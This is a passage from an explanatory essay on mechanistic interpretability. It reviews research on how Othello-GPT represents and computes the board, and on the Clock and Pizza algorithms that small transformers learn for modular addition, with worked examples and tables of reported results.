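Supporters of the linear representation hypothesis can count this as a success. The evidence seemed to show a nonlinear representation, but researchers who expected directions looked for a more natural variable and found one. By Nanda's account, Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing the colours from underlying linear features. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both Othello papers, had expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

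A sceptic would say that the researchers changed the feature until it fitted. The hypothesis didn't specify which variable would be represented linearly, so if "mine" and "yours" had failed, they could have tried another. Lee and colleagues make the same objection when they argue that no counterexample can refute the weak form.

Nanda and colleagues recognise the problem. They imagine a model that calculates the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. One could call this neuron a nonlinear representation of distance or, equally, a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

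The interventions are a good reply to the sceptic because they could have failed. Nanda and colleagues fitted the directions to the state of the board, not to the model's predictions, so nothing guaranteed that adding a direction would make the model predict the right moves for a different board. They also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. This pattern, which can be seen without training a probe, suggests that the model itself separates the moves by player.

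But the interventions alone don't show that the linear account is better, since the nonlinear edits changed a disc's owner almost as well. The linear account is better mainly because it is simpler. It adds a fixed vector instead of taking repeated gradient steps, and it uses one change of variable for the whole board. The change also makes sense given the rules, because a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player, not on their colour. A relabelling that differed from square to square would be much harder to defend.

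### How the model works out the board

We can know that the model represents the board linearly without knowing how it computes the board. Othello-GPT can't do it as a programmer would, by starting with the opening position and updating it after every move, checking all eight directions from the new disc for discs to flip. An attention head can read from earlier positions in the sequence only what previous layers have computed there, so each update that depended on the previous board would need another layer. Nanda and colleagues point out that a full game would take 60 layers, and the model has eight.

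Empty squares are easy to find because a square outside the centre is occupied if its token has appeared in the list of moves. Attention heads in the first layer copy this information to later positions. Their output for a played move points nearly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. After this step, the probe correctly classified squares as empty or occupied 98.9% of the time.

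Working out who owns each disc is harder. Nanda and colleagues found another set of linear features that record which discs the latest move flipped. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one such disc, the average error relative to the board without that flip fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The model therefore uses information about flips, but the result doesn't explain how it computes which discs a move flips.

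In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that the model uses a "bag of heuristics", meaning many independent rules for small parts of the board, and not one general rule for flipping discs. Their main example was neuron 421 in layer 1 (they number the layers from 0). Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, summarise its rule as follows:

If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then update B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

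This is a reasonable guess, because the player who has just moved is now the opponent, and a move at A4 may well have captured the discs beside it. But the rule doesn't depend on who owned those discs. If A4 captured discs along a diagonal instead, B4 and C4 may still belong to the player about to move. Lin and colleagues found that in such cases the model reached the correct state only in later layers. They also found that the rule did not carry over to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

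Probe readings for individual squares often rose and fell several times between layers before settling, as one would expect if the model added up the outputs of many unreliable rules that corrected one another's errors.

The model also appears to use local rules to choose legal moves. A move is legal if a straight line of the opponent's discs runs from its square to one of the player's own discs, and 1,036 such patterns are possible. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detected a set of these patterns for one move almost perfectly. Removing one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, compared with a 0.03% change for other squares.

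Lin and colleagues presented these as interim results and did not rule out that the model had also learned a compact algorithm. Local neurons do not rule one out, because a general rule applied to every square at once would also look like a long list of local checks. Neuron 421 is better evidence for heuristics, since its rule omits a condition that a correct flipping rule would need.

### Tests of the heuristics account

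Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each MLP neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When they replaced these well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons instead, performance dropped sharply.

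They then tested whether the neurons respond to the particular patterns in their trees. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal and ablated the neurons that the trees associated with the first pattern. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 area.

| Effect on the move | Only the first pattern present | Only the second pattern present |
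|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34% of cases | 8% of cases |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The neurons clearly matter more for the patterns their trees describe. But in about two thirds of cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability without those neurons. Singh and colleagues conclude that there are other mechanisms they have not found.

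Their evidence is also stronger for how the model chooses legal moves than for how it flips discs. The trees worked best in layers 5 and 6, after the model has computed most of the board. For the earlier stage, Singh and colleagues cite Maar (2025), who identified circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones across the whole board. They do not consider these circuits rule-based, so local heuristics may be only part of how the model tracks the flips.

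The model may not always need the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, in some games, they could read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the correct board. This happened from about move 30 and became more common towards the end of the game. Few squares are empty by then, and a larger share of them are legal moves, so a simpler method might be enough. Editing the model's representation of the board still worked in these late positions, with an average error of 0.11 compared with 1.99 without an edit, so the model seems to use the board together with some other method.

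*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the probability the model gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Imperfect heuristics could cause this, but so could missing information, since the move list doesn't show when a player has passed. *How High Is 0.6?* found that the model's top prediction is legal 99.94% of the time overall but 98.67% of the time after a pass.

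The training games also matter. Li and colleagues trained a second model on about 112,000 games from human championships, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. Cao and colleagues describe a test by Vafa and colleagues, who compared different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. The championship model could predict a move after one sequence and reject it after the other, which would not happen if it chose legal moves based only on a correct representation of the board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The model trained on random games did not have these problems.

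## Two algorithms proposed for modular addition

Othello has many rules, and nobody has fully explained how an eight-layer transformer works out the board. Modular addition is much simpler, and a one-layer transformer can learn to do it without mistakes. Adding two numbers modulo p means dividing their ordinary sum by p and keeping the remainder. On a 12-hour clock, p is 12, so 10 + 5 gives 3.

Most of the networks that researchers have analyzed place the two numbers on circles and work with angles, rather than adding the numbers and subtracting p if the sum is p or more, as a programmer would. Researchers have proposed two algorithms for how the networks combine the angles, the Clock algorithm and the Pizza algorithm.

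### The task and grokking

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. It takes three tokens, a, b and "=", and at "=" it produces 113 logits, one for each possible answer. The residual stream has 128 dimensions, the attention layer has four heads, and the MLP layer has 512 ReLU neurons. The model receives the numbers as 113 unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4.

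There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the training set contained 30% of them. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but still failed on the others. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set), its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call it grokking when a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, starts to answer new ones correctly. Power and colleagues had first reported it in 2022, in small transformers trained on several algorithmic tasks.

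### The Clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trained network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. They called this method Fourier multiplication, and it later became known as the Clock algorithm. On a 12-hour dial, for example, each number n has the angle 30n°, so the angle w between neighbouring numbers is 30°.

The embedding turns each number n into the point (cos wn, sin wn). Nanda explained on the podcast AXRP that this is easier than it looks, because the network only has to learn the sine function's values for 113 inputs, not the function in general.

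The attention and MLP layers then combine the two points according to two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

For 10 and 5, the two points are (0.5, −0.87) and (−0.87, 0.5). The identities give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which is the point at 90°, the position of the number 3. No separate step is needed to take the remainder, because angles start again after a full turn.

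Finally, each candidate answer c gets the logit

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) sin wc

For each c, cos wc and sin wc are constants that the output weights can store, so the last step is linear. The logit is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other answer. In the example, 3 gets a logit of 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 get 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the dial, gets −1.

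With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the correct answer would score 0.998, which is too close to the correct answer's score of 1 for a confident prediction. The network solves this by using several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, the angle between consecutive numbers is k/113 of a full turn. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

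At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a logit of 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 steps is almost one full turn. At frequency 35, the same answer gets −0.990. The network adds the logits from all five circles. If the circles had equal weight, the correct answer would get 5 and the wrong one only about 1.4.

### The evidence for the Clock

Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic patterns. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves, and a list of 113 values has 56 possible frequencies. The embedding had substantial components at only six of them, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The attention weights, neurons and logits were also periodic in a and b.

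They then examined the matrix that converts the 512 neurons into logits. It consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder was less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. The dot product of the neurons' activations with each direction should be proportional to cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) at the matching frequency. These formulas explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in these dot products.

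The cosine and sine of the summed angle are therefore good examples of linear features. The output weights read each along a fixed direction, and the two values together determine the answer. The sum itself, a number from 0 to 112, is not represented along a single direction.

The final logits also had the expected form. A sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), each with its own frequency w and fitted coefficient, explained 95% of the variance across all 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c.

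Nanda and colleagues tested whether these formulas captured what the network relies on by replacing or removing parts of the computation and measuring the loss. The loss is lower when the network gives the correct answer a higher probability, and it would be 4.73 if the network gave all 113 answers the same probability.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas at a single frequency | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
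| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activations | 5.27 |

The network performed slightly better when Nanda and colleagues removed everything the Clock does not use, and worse than guessing when they removed what the Clock does use. They repeated the analysis on four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had three or four important frequencies, which mostly varied from network to network, and the results were otherwise similar.

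This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe because it covers the whole path from the input to the logits. But Nanda said on AXRP that he spent a week and a half staring at the weights before he understood the algorithm, and another week or two refining the explanation. The method seemed obvious to him only in hindsight.

### How the network multiplies

The identities in the middle step multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Nanda described this multiplication as the hard part of the algorithm. A ReLU layer can't multiply two varying inputs exactly, because its output is piecewise linear and a product is curved.

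An attention head can multiply, because it multiplies values by attention weights and both depend on the input. In this network, the heads paid almost no attention to "=" itself, so the weights on a and b added up to about 1. Nanda and colleagues found that the weight on a was close to

½ + γ(cos wa − cos wb)

where γ is a constant (this leaves out a shift in the angle). With the right shift and frequency for each head, this kind of formula explained 98% to 99% of the variance in the attention weights. Suppose the value that the head reads from each number n is cos wn. The head's output is then

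½(cos wa + cos wb) + γ(cos wa − cos wb)²

Expanding the square gives a term −2γ cos wa cos wb, which contains one of the products that the identities need.

Only two of the four heads worked in this way, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two had opposite attention patterns and nearly identical values, so the products in their outputs cancelled, and together they only added the embeddings of a and b at all five frequencies. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore arise in the MLP layer. The formulas that Nanda and colleagues fitted to the neurons show that the products are present there, but not how ReLU neurons compute them.

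### What happens during grokking

Nanda and colleagues used the important frequencies to track the algorithm during training. They removed these frequencies from the logits and measured the loss on the training pairs. Removing them should disable the Clock but have little effect on memorised answers, which do not depend on a few particular frequencies.

The loss with these frequencies removed rose from about epoch 1,400 to about epoch 9,400. During this time the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the Clock, although its ordinary loss on training and test pairs barely changed. The sudden improvement on test pairs came between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what was left of the memorised solution. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks did not grok.

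The algorithm thus formed well before the network's accuracy on new pairs improved. Nanda and colleagues could detect it only because they had already worked out what to measure.

### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks trained on a known task always rediscover the same algorithm. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, using 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs. Model B was a standard transformer like the one above. In Model A, they fixed the attention so that every head gave a and b the same constant weight.

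Model A's attention layer can only add the two embeddings, so it can't multiply them as described above. Yet Model A learned the task perfectly, and its embeddings formed circles like Model B's. Zhong and colleagues proposed that it uses a different method, which they called the Pizza algorithm because it works inside the circle instead of on its edge.

The Pizza algorithm begins by averaging the two points, which gives the midpoint of the line between them:

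midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

On the 12-hour dial, the midpoint for 10 and 5 is (−0.18, −0.18), and for 8 and 7 it is (−0.68, −0.68). Both pairs add up to 3, and both midpoints lie on the same diagonal through the centre of the dial. The pair 1 and 2 also adds up to 3, and its midpoint, (0.68, 0.68), lies on the same diagonal but on the other side of the centre.

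Each of the 12 possible answers has a line through the centre. The points closer to one line than to any other form two opposite slices of the pizza, and the network has to determine which pair contains the midpoint.

To do this, it doubles the midpoint's angle. The midpoints of (10, 5) and (1, 2) have angles of 225° and 45°. Doubling gives 450° and 90°, which are the same direction and the position of the number 3. Doubling an angle normally requires multiplication too, but there is a convenient approximation that uses only absolute values:

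|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The error is never more than about 0.17. Let the midpoint be (x, y) and let r = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| be its distance from the centre. The network can then compute

|x| − |y| ≈ r cos(w(a + b))

( |x + y| − |x − y| ) / √2 ≈ r sin(w(a + b))

Each absolute value needs only two ReLU neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For the midpoint (−0.18, −0.18), the formulas give 0 and 0.26, a point 0.26 from the centre in the direction of 3.

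The last step is the same as in the Clock. Each candidate answer c gets the logit

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's logit. The first factor depends only on how far apart a and b are on the dial, so the Pizza gives the correct answer a lower logit when they are far apart.

| Pair | Correct answer | Clock logit for it | Pizza logit for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 7) | 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
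| (10, 5) | 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| (10, 4) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For (10, 5), the Pizza algorithm still gives 3 the highest logit, but the margin is small because the neighbouring answers 2 and 4 get 0.22. For (10, 4), it fails completely because the two numbers are opposite each other on the dial, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer gets a logit of 0. The pair (11, 5) has the same midpoint but a different correct answer, 4, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish the two pairs.

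### How more circles repair it

A second circle can help because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. On a circle with frequency 2, consecutive numbers are 60° apart, so 10 and 4 fall on the same point and their midpoint is as far from the centre as possible. Adding this circle rules out most wrong answers, but 2 and 8 also fall on the same point and get the same logit. No set of ordinary Pizza circles can separate 2 from 8 here on a 12-hour dial, because odd frequencies give every answer a logit of 0 for the inputs 10 and 4, and even frequencies always put 2 and 8 on the same point.

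Zhong and colleagues found that Model A also used what they call accompanying pizzas. These place the numbers at double the original frequency but read out the answer at the original frequency, with a minus sign. The logit for c is

−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c))

For (10, 4), this gives the correct answer, 2, a score of 1 and gives 8 a score of −1, which breaks the tie. On its own, the accompanying pizza gives the wrong sign for numbers that are close together, but the original pizza handles those well. With a weight of 1 on the original and one half on the accompanying pizza, the correct answer gets the highest score for every pair on the dial.

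| Pair | Original | Accompanying | Original + half of accompanying |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 7) | 0.97 | −0.87 | 0.53 |
| (10, 5) | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| (10, 4) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The weight of one half is an illustrative choice. Model A's modulus, 59, is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite and ordinary extra circles are enough in principle. Its three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite on the first circle, where the distance factor is 0.03. The distance factors on the other two circles are 0.53 and 0.34, so the model can get the answer from them.

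Zhong and colleagues measured each circle's contribution by replacing the embeddings with versions that kept only some of their principal components (the directions along which the embeddings vary most). Two components make up one circle. Model A answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three. With one circle, its accuracy dropped to zero for particular values of a − b, as expected under the Pizza algorithm. Model B, the standard transformer, still answered every pair correctly with three circles.

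Removing the accompanying pizzas from the trained Model A's embedding lowered its accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that they are more useful early in training and that weight decay later makes them largely redundant. In a similar network after 600 epochs, removing one accompanying pizza lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%.

### Telling the two algorithms apart

Both algorithms can solve the task perfectly, so Zhong and colleagues needed measures other than accuracy to tell them apart. They isolated one circle at a time in Model A and compared the resulting logits with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance on each of the three circles, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

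The Clock and Pizza formulas differ only in the distance factor, so the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance in the logits even if a network followed the Pizza formula exactly. The 75% therefore does not mean that Model A is mostly a Clock. A researcher who had tested only the Clock might have taken 75% for a partial success, so the comparison with a second candidate was more informative here than the Clock's fit alone.

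Another measure, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a logit with respect to the embeddings of a and b, taken over a random sample of inputs and outputs. Each gradient is the direction of change in the embedding that would raise the logit fastest. In the Pizza, a and b affect the output only through the sum of their embeddings, so the two gradients are identical. The Clock multiplies a's coordinates by b's, so the gradient for a depends on b and vice versa.

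Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit depends on the difference a − b. It is the typical spread of this logit among pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread among all pairs. It is close to 0 if the difference largely determines the logit, as in the Pizza algorithm, and close to 1 if the difference hardly matters.

| Measure | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (standard attention) |
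|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

By all three measures, Model A is the Pizza and Model B is closer to the Clock. (One sentence in the paper swaps the labels.) Model A fits its formula better than Model B fits its own. In an ideal Clock with one circle, the cosine similarity of the two gradients is cos(w(a − b)), which averages 0 over all pairs. Model B's average is 33.4%, which is clearly too low for the Pizza but too high for a pure Clock.

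The evidence for the Pizza is also incomplete. The approximation with absolute values shows that a ReLU layer could double the angle, but the trained networks used more complicated combinations. In a related network without attention, Zhong and colleagues traced one circle through 44 neurons and found that their weighted sum came close to a cosine of twice the midpoint's angle. For the transformers, they established the doubling only by running the MLP layer on all possible inputs, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out. This did not explain how the layer's weights produced the doubling.

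### What determines which algorithm a network learns

Model A and Model B are two extremes, so Zhong and colleagues also trained networks in between. They replaced the attention matrix M of each head with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where every entry of J is 1. They called α the attention rate. At α = 0 the attention is constant, as in Model A, and at α = 1 it is normal, as in Model B.

Networks with 128 dimensions showed a fairly sharp transition as the attention rate increased. Below a certain rate, most had the low distance irrelevance and high gradient symmetricity of the Pizza, and above it most resembled the Clock. Zhong and colleagues call this an algorithmic phase transition. All the networks in the comparison reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, so the change was visible only in their internal computation and the pattern of their logits.

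The transition from the Pizza to the Clock also required a higher attention rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network makes its linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. Consistent with this, after several attempts they obtained a Pizza in a network with normal attention and 1,024 dimensions, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%. A network can therefore learn the Pizza even when its attention can multiply, although removing that ability makes the Pizza more likely.

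Some networks near the transition may use both algorithms, the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. In one network with normal attention, a pattern like the Pizza's appeared early in training and then faded. Small changes to the architecture also had large effects. Networks without attention learned very different solutions when the two embeddings were added before a single hidden layer than when they were placed side by side in one longer vector.

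Most of the networks didn't fit either description. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular if its main embedding components matched waves almost perfectly, and left the others out of their main comparison. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers passed this test. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. These networks also added correctly, but Zhong and colleagues left explaining how to later research.

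### A known task does not determine the algorithm

Zhong and colleagues concluded that even a simple task can have a surprising variety of learned solutions. Their networks all trained on the same kind of addition problems, but the algorithm they learned varied with the attention rate, the width and sometimes the random starting weights. A network that adds perfectly modulo 59 therefore doesn't necessarily use the Clock, even if another network trained on the same task does.

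Finding the linear features does not show which algorithm a model uses either. In both Model A and Model B, a linear probe could recover each number's coordinates on the circles from its embedding, and the output weights read the cosine and sine of the summed angle along fixed directions. In the Pizza algorithm, the distance factor scales the cosine and sine, but the directions play the same role. The algorithms differ in the nonlinear step between the two sets of features. To tell them apart, Zhong and colleagues had to examine how the logits vary with a − b and how they respond to small changes in each embedding.

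Later researchers have therefore had to be more careful about which algorithm they claim to have found. Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, trained transformers on addition modulo 113 while restricting most of their weights to two or three values. Li hoped these networks would learn a simpler, discrete method, perhaps one closer to what a programmer would write. Instead, the networks grokked and developed a few dominant frequencies, like ordinary networks but with more noise. Li could say that they used a similar method based on waves but, citing Zhong and colleagues, could not say exactly which algorithm it was.

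Researchers dispute the distinction between the two algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks with constant attention and networks with normal attention implement the same algorithm, but *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the network of Nanda and colleagues as a Clock.

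## Later explanations of the same modular addition networks

By 2023, researchers knew the inputs and outputs of the MLP layer in these networks, but not how its neurons compute the outputs from the inputs. Zhong and colleagues had only checked the layer's output for every pair of numbers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) argue that such a check gives no understanding of how the layer works.

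### How ReLU neurons double an angle

Yip and colleagues studied one-layer transformers with constant attention, which add modulo 59 and use the Pizza algorithm. The MLP layer of such a network receives the midpoint of the two input points on each circle. Most of its neurons respond mainly to one circle, and each has its own phase φ. Apart from a constant, a neuron's value before ReLU is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

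The first factor is the Pizza's distance factor, which is the same for every neuron on the circle. The second is largest when the midpoint's angle, w(a + b)/2, equals −φ. The neuron's output weight for answer c is close to cos(wc + 2φ), which is largest when the answer's angle, wc, equals −2φ. So a neuron that responds most to midpoints at a certain angle raises the logits of answers at twice that angle.

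Five neurons with phases 72° apart are enough to show the effect on the 12-hour dial. If the inputs are 1 and 2, their midpoint is at 45° and the correct answer, 3, is at 90°. The table leaves out the distance factor, which is 0.97 for these inputs.

| Phase φ | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Weight for answer 3 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 72° | −0.45 | 0 | −0.59 | 0 |
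| 144° | −0.99 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 216° | −0.16 | 0 | −0.95 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

Multiplying each answer's total by the spacing between the phases (72°, or 1.26 radians) gives a score of 0.66 for answer 3, 0.56 for answer 2, 0.58 for answer 4 and −0.66 for answer 9, which is opposite 3 on the dial. The correct answer, 3, has the highest score, although no single neuron computes the doubled angle.

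This is numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. With infinitely many neurons and evenly spread phases, the sum becomes

∫ ReLU( cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ) ) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs over a full turn, from −π to π. With five neurons, the result for answer 3 was 0.66, and the exact value is 0.67. If the distance factor is negative, different neurons become active, but the integral stays the same. Multiplying it by the size of the distance factor gives the Pizza logit.

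### How well the integral describes trained networks

The network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely had 512 neurons and four main frequencies. On one circle, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged about 3°. Across all inputs, the sums differed from the exact integrals by 3% to 5%.

They also wanted a guarantee that didn't depend on running all the inputs. The curve in the integral has a limited slope, so a narrow rectangle cannot be far from it. They added the largest possible error for each rectangle to the error from phases that are not exactly doubled, which gave a bound on the total error for every pair of numbers. The time needed to compute this bound grows linearly with the number of parameters. A relative error bound of 1 or more would be useless, because an output of zero would satisfy it.

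| Frequency | Actual relative error | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds show that the explanation captures something real about the weights, but they are at least ten times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues say this is because they do not completely understand the integration. Rectangles that are too wide partly make up for gaps next to them, and the researchers found no efficient way to account for this.

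The account fits most networks. In 100 of 151 networks trained with different random seeds, each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. Of those 100 networks, 78 had doubled phases that fitted closely on every main circle, and 54 had phases that were roughly evenly spread. The integration error was below 10% on 295 of the 100 networks' 358 circles.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found doubled and evenly spread phases in two-layer networks that add modulo 23. They describe the result as a majority vote. Each neuron gives a noisy signal, and the even spread of phases cancels the noise.

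### A Pizza network with Clock logits

Yip and colleagues expected Pizza logits based on the integral, but the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the network's logits, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula, even though constant attention can't multiply the two inputs.

The difference came from a smaller wave in each neuron, usually at twice the neuron's main frequency. This wave adds what Zhong and colleagues called an accompanying pizza. The accompanying pizza is largest where the original Pizza logit is smallest, so the two together depend much less on the distance between a and b.

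Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza formula fitted Model A better, but they isolated one circle at a time, which probably removed the wave at double the frequency. A good fit to Clock logits therefore doesn't show that a network multiplies sines and cosines in its attention layer. The similar fit that Nanda and colleagues reported does not by itself rule out a Pizza algorithm with good compensation.

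### Neurons as sums of two waves

Yip and colleagues explained only networks with constant attention. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked for a description that also covers normal attention, networks without attention, and networks with up to four layers. It begins with what they call a simple neuron, whose value before ReLU is the sum of one wave in a and one in b:

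cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

Its output weight for answer c is proportional to cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). If the two phases are equal, their sum is 2φ, the doubled phase that Yip and colleagues found.

McCracken and colleagues fitted this formula to trained networks and replaced the neurons with the fitted versions. In most of the training settings they tried, the networks still answered every pair correctly. The formula fitted the first layer well in every architecture. In later layers of transformers, many neurons also needed a wave in a + b, which is not the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. The formula fitted wider networks better, because narrower ones had more neurons with a second frequency.

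The simple neuron has been observed in these networks, but it is not mathematically necessary. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with one neuron need not use a single frequency. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a neuron with nearly the predicted form outside plain addition, in a transformer that has to both assign values and add them, although one neuron is limited evidence.

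### The Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues then proposed that all these networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, if a modulus is the product of numbers with no common factor, then the remainders after division by those numbers determine the answer. On the 12-hour dial, 12 = 3 × 4. To add 10 and 5, one can work out the two remainders separately:

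- 10 + 5 leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3, so the answer is 0, 3, 6 or 9.
- 10 + 5 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, so the answer is 3, 7 or 11.

Only 3 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder.

A wave can pick out a coset. On the dial, cos(120°n) is 1 for 0, 3, 6 and 9 and −0.5 for every other number, so only that coset remains after ReLU. This requires a frequency that shares a factor with the modulus, so it can't be done exactly with 59, which is prime. But a wave with frequency 17 is highest at 0 and then at 7 and 52, because moving 7 numbers along changes the angle by only 1/59 of a turn. The numbers 38, 45, 52, 0, 7, 14 and 21 all give values above 0.94, and McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset.

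In their approximate version of the theorem, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and the correct answer is the number that scores well on all of them. They derived how many frequencies this needs, assuming that the frequencies are random and that each contributes a Clock logit of equal size. Five frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59, and 13 for a modulus of a million, to give a 90% chance that the correct logit exceeds every other by more than a tenth of its own size. The number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in trained networks.

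Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception, because they learn every available frequency. With a second layer or a trainable embedding, they learn only a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

The comparison with the theorem is less informative than the formula for the neurons. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons are active only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that this would be true of any wave, because they define an approximate coset as a run of neighbouring points on the neuron's circle. Also, the exact cosets of two numbers determine the coset of their sum, which isn't true of approximate cosets. If a and b each leave remainder 0 when divided by 3, so does their sum. But if a and b are each within three steps of 0 on the frequency-17 circle, their sum may be six steps away. The network therefore has to keep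 track of each number's position on the circle, which the angles already represent.

Some of the evidence favours the theorem. For modulus 66, all the architectures learned frequencies that give exact cosets more often than other frequencies. But McCracken and colleagues had first expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever the modulus allowed it, and networks often learned only one frequency that gave exact cosets, alongside others that did not. Neurons behaved alike for both kinds of frequency.

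### The same disc in both published networks

McCracken and colleagues still regarded the Clock and the Pizza as very different ways to carry out one general method. Seven months later, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, argued that this distinction was mistaken. They downloaded one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and grouped the neurons in each by frequency. They then looked at the pre-ReLU values of a whole group for all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

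In both networks, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in these values. Plotting each pair of inputs using the two components gave the same disc for both networks. Each point was the sum of the two input points on the circle, as expected from the Pizza algorithm.

The evidence against the Clock is that the points fill the disc. If a group of neurons received the Clock's summed angle, its points would all lie on the rim of the disc, because the Clock has no distance factor. The 99% figure alone would not have distinguished the algorithms, because such a group would also need only two components, the cosine and sine of w(a + b).

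A short calculation shows where the disc comes from. If a neuron has the same phase for both inputs, then

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The two expressions in brackets are the coordinates of the sum of the two points. Each neuron in the group applies different weights to these same two coordinates, so both coordinates are linear features in the sense of the weak hypothesis.

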